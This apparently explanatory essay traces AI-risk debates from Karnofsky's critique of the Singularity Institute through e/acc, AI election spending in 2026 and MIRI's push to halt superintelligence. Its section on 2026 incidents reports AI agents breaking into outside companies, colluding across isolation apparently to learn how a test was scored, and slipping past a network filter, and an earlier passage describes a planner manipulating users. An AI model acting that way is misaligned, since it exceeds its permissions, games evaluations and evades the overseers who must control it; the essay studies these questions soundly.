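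Tallinn thought people could easily turn such a program into an agent by writing a short second program that kept asking the first which data to send over the internet, and then sent it. In his example, the second program's goal was to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. He also expected developers to ask the AGI how to improve its own code, especially if they had rivals. Karnofsky answered that someone greedy for power would use the AGI to design weapons and would have no use for the Institute's research on friendliness, while a careful person would not let it act unsupervised. Both thought the program would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they disagreed about whether the Institute's research would help.

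Tallinn and Karnofsky each thought the other's argument relied on too many assumptions. According to Tallinn, the Institute's work would be worthless only if the first AGI resembled Google Maps, had no side effects and was never used to build a different kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people with specialised AI tools would overtake the Institute's work before any AGI existed. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at philosophy might quickly rediscover everything the Institute had found.

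Both men also had to guess how people would build AGI. Karnofsky doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because it would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He expected programmers to work out how people make predictions and write that method into a program, and he counted on people being able to inspect the program's separate steps. Instead, developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, which gave the networks broad abilities that nobody had written into them and that researchers still only partly understand.

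### Three objections and the replies

In his 2012 post, Karnofsky first considered a best case in which the Institute had built an AGI and written an apparently airtight argument that its goals were friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the Institute then let the AGI reshape the world. The goals might be wrong, the programmers might have expressed the right goals badly, or the AGI might misunderstand the world. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for his work on cryptography, had pointed out that experts often prove a code secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Cryptographers can fix the code and try again, but the Institute might have only one attempt.

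Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, agreed that the problem was extremely hard and added more ways to fail, such as designers who were not clever enough or who preferred an AI that gave them control of the universe. But he thought the objection was strong only if someone had a safer alternative. If every way of building AGI was likely to end in disaster, he argued, research that raised the chance of success from 1 per cent to 10 was valuable. Karnofsky replied that better tools might later help people find better approaches. On his figures, the natural conclusion is that nobody should launch such a machine yet, which is close to the position the Institute eventually reached.

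In 2012 he again proposed the tool as an alternative to the agent. A tool calculates which action would best serve a goal and shows the answer to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect AGI to do so too. An AGI with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone, and researchers could use it to test ideas for a safe agent. He complained that the Institute assumed AGI would be an agent, and concluded that its approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development.

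Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that a tool sounds safe only while people describe it in English. A real planner cannot check every possible action. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and a real-world planner would face far more possibilities. It would have to choose which plans to consider, so its advice would depend on how it searched as well as on its goal. To outdo people at hard problems, it would also have to do original research and write programs.

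The user would then have to understand the advice. If the planner recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check that it would work. Programmers could reward the planner for explanations that people find clear and accurate, but the planner would then choose its words for their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die of it, and he kills himself in despair, which meets his request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

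The example answers Karnofsky's claim that a tool would have no reason to manipulate people, because it shows that a program can do so without wanting anything. It does not show that every tool would. If nobody has optimised a program's explanations, the program might just be hard to understand, and its users could still reject a plan that confused them.

Yudkowsky also defended the Institute against the charge of ignoring an obvious idea, noting that Good, Vinge and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had all thought about the subject without proposing a tool as the answer. He added that plenty of software acts without asking anyone, such as programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares within a fraction of a second. People include a human in the process only when the human's advice is worth the cost and delay. Muehlhauser warned that even if six teams were careful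 enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent because agents are more powerful.

The history of AI since then partly supports both sides. ChatGPT at first answered questions and left any action to its users, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies then turned similar models into agents by connecting them to web browsers, files and other software so that the models could carry out whole tasks. Tallinn had predicted how easily people could do this, and Muehlhauser had explained why they would want to. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still matters to anyone deciding how much freedom to give an AI.

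Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a chain of specific assumptions, in particular a sudden jump from ordinary software to AGI. If AI improved gradually, better tools would change the world and make the earlier theory useless. Programmers might also be unable to make a system intelligent without making it helpful, since they judge many programs by whether the answers are useful to people. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

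Muehlhauser replied that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people want, and that research now could improve the odds of a good outcome. This argument did not depend on a sudden jump. He described the Institute's purpose as training experts who could judge many different designs, including tools, and notice when earlier work had become obsolete.

This is a stronger argument for research on AI safety than the Institute's original one, but a weaker argument for funding the Institute. Donors can check whether a small group has proved a theorem it promised, but it is harder to check whether the group has become generally wise about AI. Karnofsky made this point in his response, writing that the broader the Institute's mission, the more impressive its people needed to be.

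A reader of Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, asked why governments could not ban dangerous AI research. Muehlhauser answered that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, while AI research needs only "a few computers". That was reasonable in 2012, but training the most capable models now takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find.

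### Doubts about the Institute itself

Karnofsky usually judged a charity by whether its programme had worked elsewhere. Nobody had ever made a superintelligence safe, so he had to judge the Institute by its people. He complained that its arguments were unclear and that it lacked impressive supporters. Its admirers often mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both speak at Summits and thought they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions.

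Karnofsky also thought the Institute avoided tests of its own ability. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and their admirers pointed to Yudkowsky's essays as evidence. Karnofsky had enjoyed the essays, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that their author can play. He wanted to see a successful product, a prestigious prize or some other achievement that outsiders could recognise. In the 2011 exchange he had suggested that the Institute develop something it could sell, such as translation software. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use.

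Both have a point. A group can be good at studying a distant danger without being good at selling software, and commercial work would take up its time. But a group with no outside test can be wrong for decades without noticing. The Institute had already made one such mistake in 2000, when Yudkowsky announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived.

Karnofsky's plainest complaint was that he had seen no satisfactory public explanation of the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, about 22 per cent of its budget for the year. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone who knew about the board's discussion wrote that the board had expected to lose donors by reporting the theft, but reported it anyway because it owed them honesty and because people who steal from charities often go on to steal from others. Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper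 so that an accountant could eventually audit the accounts.

Muehlhauser conceded most of the criticism of how the Institute had been run. Commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the Institute was undergoing comprehensive changes. But he defended the time its staff spent on LessWrong and the Summit. He argued that a serious research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute had to find supporters before it could get the money or the mathematicians.

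Karnofsky still thought reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a promising area for philanthropy, and advised interested donors to put money aside until a better organisation appeared. Wei Dai asked him how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the Institute's donors took his advice. A new group would have to find the same rare researchers and earn the trust of the same donors. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to improve the Institute than to replace it.

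### Pascal's mugging

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, because so much was at stake. He thought this was a form of "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle that Yudkowsky had described in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless you give him five dollars. If he threatens 10³⁰ people, and you think there is one chance in 10²⁴ that he is telling the truth, paying him saves a million lives on average. If you ask for better odds, he can name a larger number. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God.

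Anyone who follows expected value without limit will give money to whoever claims the largest benefits. A singularity campaign is open to the same abuse, since campaigners can always increase the claimed benefits by counting more galaxies.

Karnofsky's answer was that people should combine an estimate with what they already know about similar claims. Most charities do only a moderate amount of good, so a rough calculation that finds an astonishing one is probably mistaken. Suppose that the value of giving opportunities follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a value of *X* with a standard error of *s*, the best combined estimate is

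*X* / (1 + *s*²)

When the error is as large as the estimate, this becomes *X* / (1 + *X*²). An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to 0.001. Past a certain point, donors have less reason to give as the claimed benefit grows.

The formula explains why a rough estimate of eight lives per dollar deserves less trust than a careful estimate of $2,300 per life. But it depends on the bell curve, which makes extraordinary opportunities practically impossible. Such opportunities exist, since the campaign against smallpox did far more good per dollar than an average health programme. If donors allow for a few more of them, large estimates shrink much less.

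Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another leading figure at the Institute, agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of success was not a good enough reason to donate, but they disagreed with him about whether the chance was tiny. Tallinn put the chance of an AI disaster at over 10 per cent, which is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. One defender of the Institute also argued that large consequences do not make a claim improbable. Global warming, for example, has enormous consequences, but basic physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

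This answers doubts about the danger, but not doubts about whether a donation would help prevent it. AI may have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster while one person's gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Acting on a small chance of making a difference is not necessarily a Pascal's mugging either. One vote may have only a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and many people still think it worth voting for the sake of the whole country. But voters can roughly estimate their chance from how often past elections were close, while donors to the Institute had no comparable record.

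### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky stayed in touch with the Institute after it became MIRI. In October 2013, he questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about who was doing what (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Three months later, he said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks in general and saw no sharp line between those and extinction risks (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, *Conversation on existential risk*, 2014). On this view, the cause depended less on the far future, since a disaster that kills a billion people is terrible even if humanity recovers.

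By then Karnofsky was building a separate grant-making programme, which became Open Philanthropy. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who had read a draft of the 2012 critique. In May 2016 Karnofsky named risks from advanced AI as a priority for the programme. He put the chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, close to the figure Tallinn had given him five years earlier.

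That September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had for some time considered Pascal's mugging his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. He had also assumed that if the danger were serious, the relevant experts would already have examined it. Conversations with AI researchers persuaded him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' lack of concern was weaker evidence than he had thought. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent, so he no longer needed an argument from tiny probabilities.

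Even after Karnofsky changed his mind, Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research, which outside reviewers had found unimpressive. It published these reservations when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of outside recognition in 2012. Further grants of over $2 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020 brought the total to roughly $14 million, or 26 times the Institute's budget for 2009.

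In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave more than twice as much to OpenAI, then a nonprofit trying to build AGI. The $30 million grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky. He hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, but the money also helped the young laboratory compete. In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had doubted the image of the bomb in 2011.

Other donors and universities had also taken up the cause. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how AI safety began as the hobby of "a few weird transhumanists" and became a respectable field, with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and researchers at several leading universities. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because he expected their solutions to fail. Effective altruists came to treat AI as one of their most important causes, and in 2025 the careers charity 80,000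 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well.

### Whether the cause is still neglected

The early case relied heavily on how little anyone was spending. An extra $1 million in 2009 would have almost tripled the Institute's budget. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Another $1 million would add only 2.5 per cent to that programme, which was part of what donors, governments and companies spent on AI safety.

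By the usual test for a cause area, an extra dollar therefore does much less good than it did in 2009. The $40 million is about 74 times the Institute's old budget. If the value of a dollar fell in the same proportion, Salamon's estimate would drop from eight lives per dollar to about one life per $9, which is still over 200 times better than the nets. More spending by others weakens her argument but doesn't overturn it. Her conclusion depended much more on how far research would reduce the risk, and the field's growth has not made this effect much easier to measure.

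Spending on AI itself has grown far more. Technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2025, and they continued at that scale in 2026. Spending on safety research is still tiny by comparison. The gap shows what investors will pay for, but it does not show that another dollar for safety would achieve much. That dollar could achieve little if the problem is too hard or the companies ignore the results, or a great deal if one of them uses a method outside researchers found.

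Effective altruists adopted a narrower cause than the one Yudkowsky had campaigned for in 2000. Open Philanthropy called it "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and a donor could support it while hoping that superintelligence would arrive late or never. Karnofsky accepted that AI might bring enormous benefits, but he did not argue that charities should hasten them.

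## Effective accelerationism and the lobby for faster AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that calls for technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. A few anonymous Twitter users started it in 2022, partly in protest at the effective altruists who had made AI risk one of their main causes. By 2026 investors with similar aims were spending tens of millions of dollars on American elections to keep AI regulation light.

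### Anonymous accounts and a manifesto

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022. Several people replied by asking what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name joins effective altruism to accelerationism, an older idea of the British philosopher Nick Land, who thought capitalism would remake society and eventually do without humans. In a Twitter conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff said that he and his friends had started "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and had bonded over it. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

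Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who was also anonymous, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They thought markets and technology were carrying civilisation towards a "technocapital singularity", and they wanted to hasten it. This makes them singularitarians by Yudkowsky's 2000 definition, although they despised the caution he had since adopted. Turing Church's sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* presents e/acc as a return to what its author and others used to discuss on the Extropian mailing lists, such as nanotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement.

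Marc Andreessen, the "pmarca" of the transcript's title and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas a much larger audience. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long list of statements that mostly begin "We believe". He included Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its patron saints, and listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the bad ideas he called the enemy.

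### The reasons for haste

**Material benefit.** Andreessen names three sources of economic growth in the manifesto: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep raising living standards. He thinks cheap energy and AI could let the Earth support 50 billion people. Beff and bayeslord make a grander version of the argument, in which civilisation grows by capturing more and more of the universe's energy. Most people who fear AI also expect it to bring large benefits. But these benefits are a better argument for having AI than for having it quickly, since people will get them only if AI does what they want.

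Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this was "a form of murder". The same charge would apply to a drug regulator who delays a treatment to find out whether it is poisonous. Bostrom weighed these deaths against the risk that AI kills everyone. Andreessen dismissed that risk, and in an essay of June 2023 he called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "superstitious handwave". His argument is sound if the risk is zero, but otherwise he needs an estimate of how much a delay would reduce it.

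Beff and bayeslord rely most on the argument against central control, which Andreessen also makes. They argue that regulators have simple models of a society that is too complex to predict, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt official at the top can spoil the whole system. A market, they say, lets many people try different things and copies what works. They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection in support, which relates how fast a population's average fitness improves to how much fitness varies within it.

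Suppose, for example, that half of an industry's output comes from firms that grow by 2 per cent a year and half from firms that grow by 6 per cent. Average growth starts at 4 per cent and rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, as the faster firms take a larger share. If the two groups grew by 0 and 8 per cent instead, average growth would still start at 4 per cent but would rise four times as much.

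Selection of this kind works only if somebody survives the failures. If 20 developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that killed everyone, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18 per cent a year. Adding developers for the sake of variety would then increase the danger. The accelerationists still have a point, because a single authority controlling all AI could also make mistakes, or become a tyranny that nobody can remove.

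**National rivalry.** In the same June 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China might dominate it. Beff and bayeslord mention the Chinese Communist Party only as an example of surveillance that they think would fail. Their theory weakens Andreessen's argument, since it implies that a country with a centrally planned economy should fall behind on its own. His argument also supports keeping a lead over China, which the United States could do without building AI faster, by restricting exports of AI chips. Some supporters of AI regulation want it to do that.

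**Successors to humanity.** Beff and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They thought consciousness would have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and that people would one day see a preference for the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. This view, which some writers call successionism, has other supporters. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. Andreessen doesn't share this view, because he expects people to own and control AI. Accepting machine successors is different from wanting people dead, and Beff's defenders complain that critics confuse the two.

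Beff and bayeslord based their case on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy. They took this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations. But the theorem behind this claim compares the likelihood of a process with that of the same process in reverse. A process that creates entropy equal to 10 times Boltzmann's constant is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. That explains why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves, but it does not show that a growing civilisation is more likely than a stable one. The Sun, which has no intelligence, disperses energy about 20 trillion times as fast as all human activity.

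Even a correct prediction would not show that the result was good. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Beff and bayeslord also said that nobody need fear unconscious "zombie" machines because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they had no evidence for this. If they were wrong and unconscious machines filled the universe, their own goal of spreading consciousness would fail.

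### Mechanize and the Effective Altruism Forum

Some people inside effective altruism made a more modest case for speed. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and founded Mechanize. The company creates tasks and simulated workplaces where developers can train AI to do people's jobs, and it aims eventually to automate all work. Chris Leong, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, called its decision to start with software engineering "even more irresponsible than we previously thought".

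Barnett replied that he didn't expect AI that writes software to set off an intelligence explosion, but that he would still defend the work if he did. He argued that faster AI would bring medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today without "predictably" causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. He was claiming only that nobody had good enough grounds to expect haste to make the distant future worse, not that haste was safe.

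In the rough calculation for people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. On that basis, if Mechanize brought AI forward by a day, that would justify adding only about 0.002 points to the risk, which is too small a change to measure. People should therefore oppose the company if they think rushing makes accidents even slightly more likely, and support it if they think speed makes no difference to safety.

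Leong asked why anyone would "throw more fuel on the fire" when AI was already advancing so fast. He accepted that acceleration might make sense if AGI were far off, because people might need its help before someone caused a catastrophe with biotechnology. But he thought Barnett could wait until progress stalled. In the same discussion, a critic who considered extinction unlikely still thought a one-in-1,000 risk of it was very bad. Another participant pointed out that one of the founders had predicted AGI in 30 to 40 years. On that forecast, many people alive today would die before AGI arrived, so the founders had more reason to want speed than colleagues who expected it within five years.

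In an essay later that year, Mechanize's founders argued that full automation was coming whatever any one group did, because inventors tend to make the same discovery independently once the necessary technology exists. If that is right, the company can do little harm or good, since somebody else would soon have built the same products. The founders' case depends on their work affecting how soon the benefits arrive but not how safe AI turns out to be.

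Leong suspected that the founders did not want to wait because they would miss the chance to profit from the AI boom, though he admitted that he could not know this. A commenter raised a less personal version of this worry, observing that optimists about AI can find well-paid work that they would have to give up if they changed their minds. This can bias honest people without their noticing.

The most bitter complaint on the forum was about trust. One commenter said Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million, partly because better forecasts might help people manage the risks. Leong thought other research groups would now hesitate to hire people who disagreed with them, or to share information with such people. Someone replied that if an institute hires only people who fear AGI and expect it soon, its forecasts will confirm those beliefs. Another suggested looking for people who are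 unsure when AGI will come but still don't want to hasten it, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### From memes to election funds

Verdon began promoting e/acc in Washington in early 2024, when he joined the board of the Alliance for the Future, a small nonprofit led by Brian Chau that campaigned against AI regulation. Investors had more influence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

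In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing Leading the Future, a new $100 million super PAC network. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that would "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It used the arguments from material benefit and national rivalry but left out thermodynamics and machine successors. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who supported the fund, also liked the original version of e/acc. He had interviewed Verdon and called e/acc "the antidote" to decades of gloomy stories about technology.

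Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network run by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, wanted stricter safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the network's priorities included limiting chip exports and opposing any override of state laws unless Congress first passed a strong national standard.

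In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) explained the donation by saying that powerful AI might act against its users' intentions and beyond their control. It gave another $20 million in July and said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites federal records showing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

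The sums in the table below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared soon after the November 2026 elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

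Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covers only races for Congress. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida.

Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary that June and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the fund did not gain an opponent of regulation. It may have hoped to frighten other legislators, but it also energised its opponents. A week after the vote, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that a quarter of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days. Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested,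 and the fund's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

The networks' advertisements made little attempt to persuade voters to want faster AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another recommended a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The lobby for faster AI had good reason to avoid the subject of AI. In an exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and by election day voters had rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots.

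Leading the Future's higher win rate, 85 per cent to Public First's 59 per cent, does not make it the more effective fund. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, used earlier by the cryptocurrency industry, in which a fund gives small sums to candidates who are sure to win, earning their goodwill and improving its record. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

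Candidates supported by AI or cryptocurrency funds lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had results by the following morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The AI lobby's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where two funds linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

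The elections were still not a referendum on the speed of AI. Democrats won control of Congress in a national swing against Trump's party, and many Republicans backed by Public First lost as well. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a Republican lobbyist told them the appeal to "beat China" had failed in the places where it mattered most. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

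Leading the Future may yet get much of what it wants, because it only has to help block bills, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to pass. It also ended the campaign with just over $20 million. But it cannot count on the politicians it supported. Donalds came out in favour of state regulation of AI, and the Utah Democrat called for federal "guardrails".

### Speed and the incidents of 2026

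While the funds fought over regulation, security incidents at AI companies gave both sides new evidence about the effects of developing AI quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests since April.

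Critics of acceleration fear that it leaves less time for safety work. Accelerationists answer that engineers learn to make a technology safe by building and using it, as they did with aircraft. The July attack partly supports them, because nobody could have learned by studying a weaker system how 1,200 agents would cooperate. But the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier. People can learn from accidents only if they notice them, and the company's monitoring had not kept up with its agents.

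OpenAI then slowed down. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 20 September, another agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI responded with a wider pause and shelved the release of its next model, Reuters reported. A second escape within a month of the restart suggests the company resumed before it had solved the problem.

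Another danger is that rivals speed up in response. Accelerationists think rivals will race anyway, so a careful company that holds back only gives the lead to a careless one. Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September, while OpenAI's latest models were on hold. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because companies prepare such releases months in advance. The incidents also made some rivals more cautious. Anthropic paused part of its training for several weeks. After Amodei published an essay in September calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Promises are easy to make, but they show that one company's restraint can encourage another's.

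Businesses that profit from speed can also take over an idealistic cause. In 2023 Andreessen made a similar charge against campaigners for AI rules, comparing them to the preachers who supported Prohibition on principle and the smugglers who supported it for profit. The comparison may fit Anthropic, which could benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. But the commercial interest in speed is larger, because companies that sell AI earn more when they release it sooner. A movement for speed will therefore find rich allies whether or not its arguments are good. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was mixed. It gave up revenue to delay a model, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, although its president's fund had also wanted a single national rulebook.

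Finally, some decisions cannot be reversed. Accelerationists reply that excessive caution can also last for generations, and many of them point to nuclear power, which strict regulation helped to hold back for decades. People who die waiting for a cure are also lost for good. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that delay does no harm. Unlike a bad law, however, extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. The incidents of 2026 were all recoverable because the companies could switch off their agents and repair the damage. That may not be possible with a future system that can copy itself to computers its developers do not control, and a campaign for speed brings such a system closer before anyone knows how to stop it.

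### Buterin's defensive acceleration

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a compromise in his essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done far more good than harm and that central control was dangerous. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it might replace people as the most powerful species. He suggested speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He called this approach "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy.

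Buterin's examples of defensive technology included vaccines, air filters, quick tests for new diseases, software that programmers can prove secure, and tools that help people check what they read. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin cared more about who would run the defences. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains helped people govern themselves by making the country hard to conquer. He argued that good defences would let people live safely without a powerful authority watching over everyone.

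This answers some objections to e/acc. Air filters do not shorten the time available for safety work, and a rival who copies them makes nobody less safe. But AI itself is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and criminals exploit them. In September 2026 OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full access to the hacking abilities of its newest model, so that defenders could benefit first. This favours defence, but it lets one company choose the defenders, which is the sort of central control that Buterin wanted to avoid.

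He also came to doubt that defence would be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. In January 2025 he proposed making users, developers and owners of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that failed, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies reauthorised them every week.

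## The campaigns to stop or slow superintelligence

Buterin wanted governments to be able to halt AI in an emergency. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, thinks the emergency has already begun. It once hoped to create a superintelligence, but now asks governments to stop anyone from building one. Its allies include AI scientists, religious leaders, politicians on the left and right, and some employees of the AI companies. They disagree about how much AI development to stop, for how long, and whether a superintelligence should ever be built.

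### MIRI's reversal

For almost twenty years MIRI hoped to work out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone could build one. In 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI advanced quickly, and in March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

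In January 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its first priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so partly because its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend) in time. The other reason was that they had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time. That May, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) summed up the new objective as "Shut it Down" and stated that nothing less than a worldwide halt would prevent disaster.

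Safety research and a treaty to delay superintelligence were both long shots, and a hypothetical example shows why MIRI switched from the first to the second. Suppose that safety research needs 30 years and superintelligence is ten years away. Researchers who doubled their speed would still finish five years late, while a treaty that delayed superintelligence by 20 years would give them enough time at their present pace. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* accepted this reasoning but wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical ability could learn to campaign. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI said it did not know how many of its old donors would fund political work, though it thought its new case was much simpler to explain.

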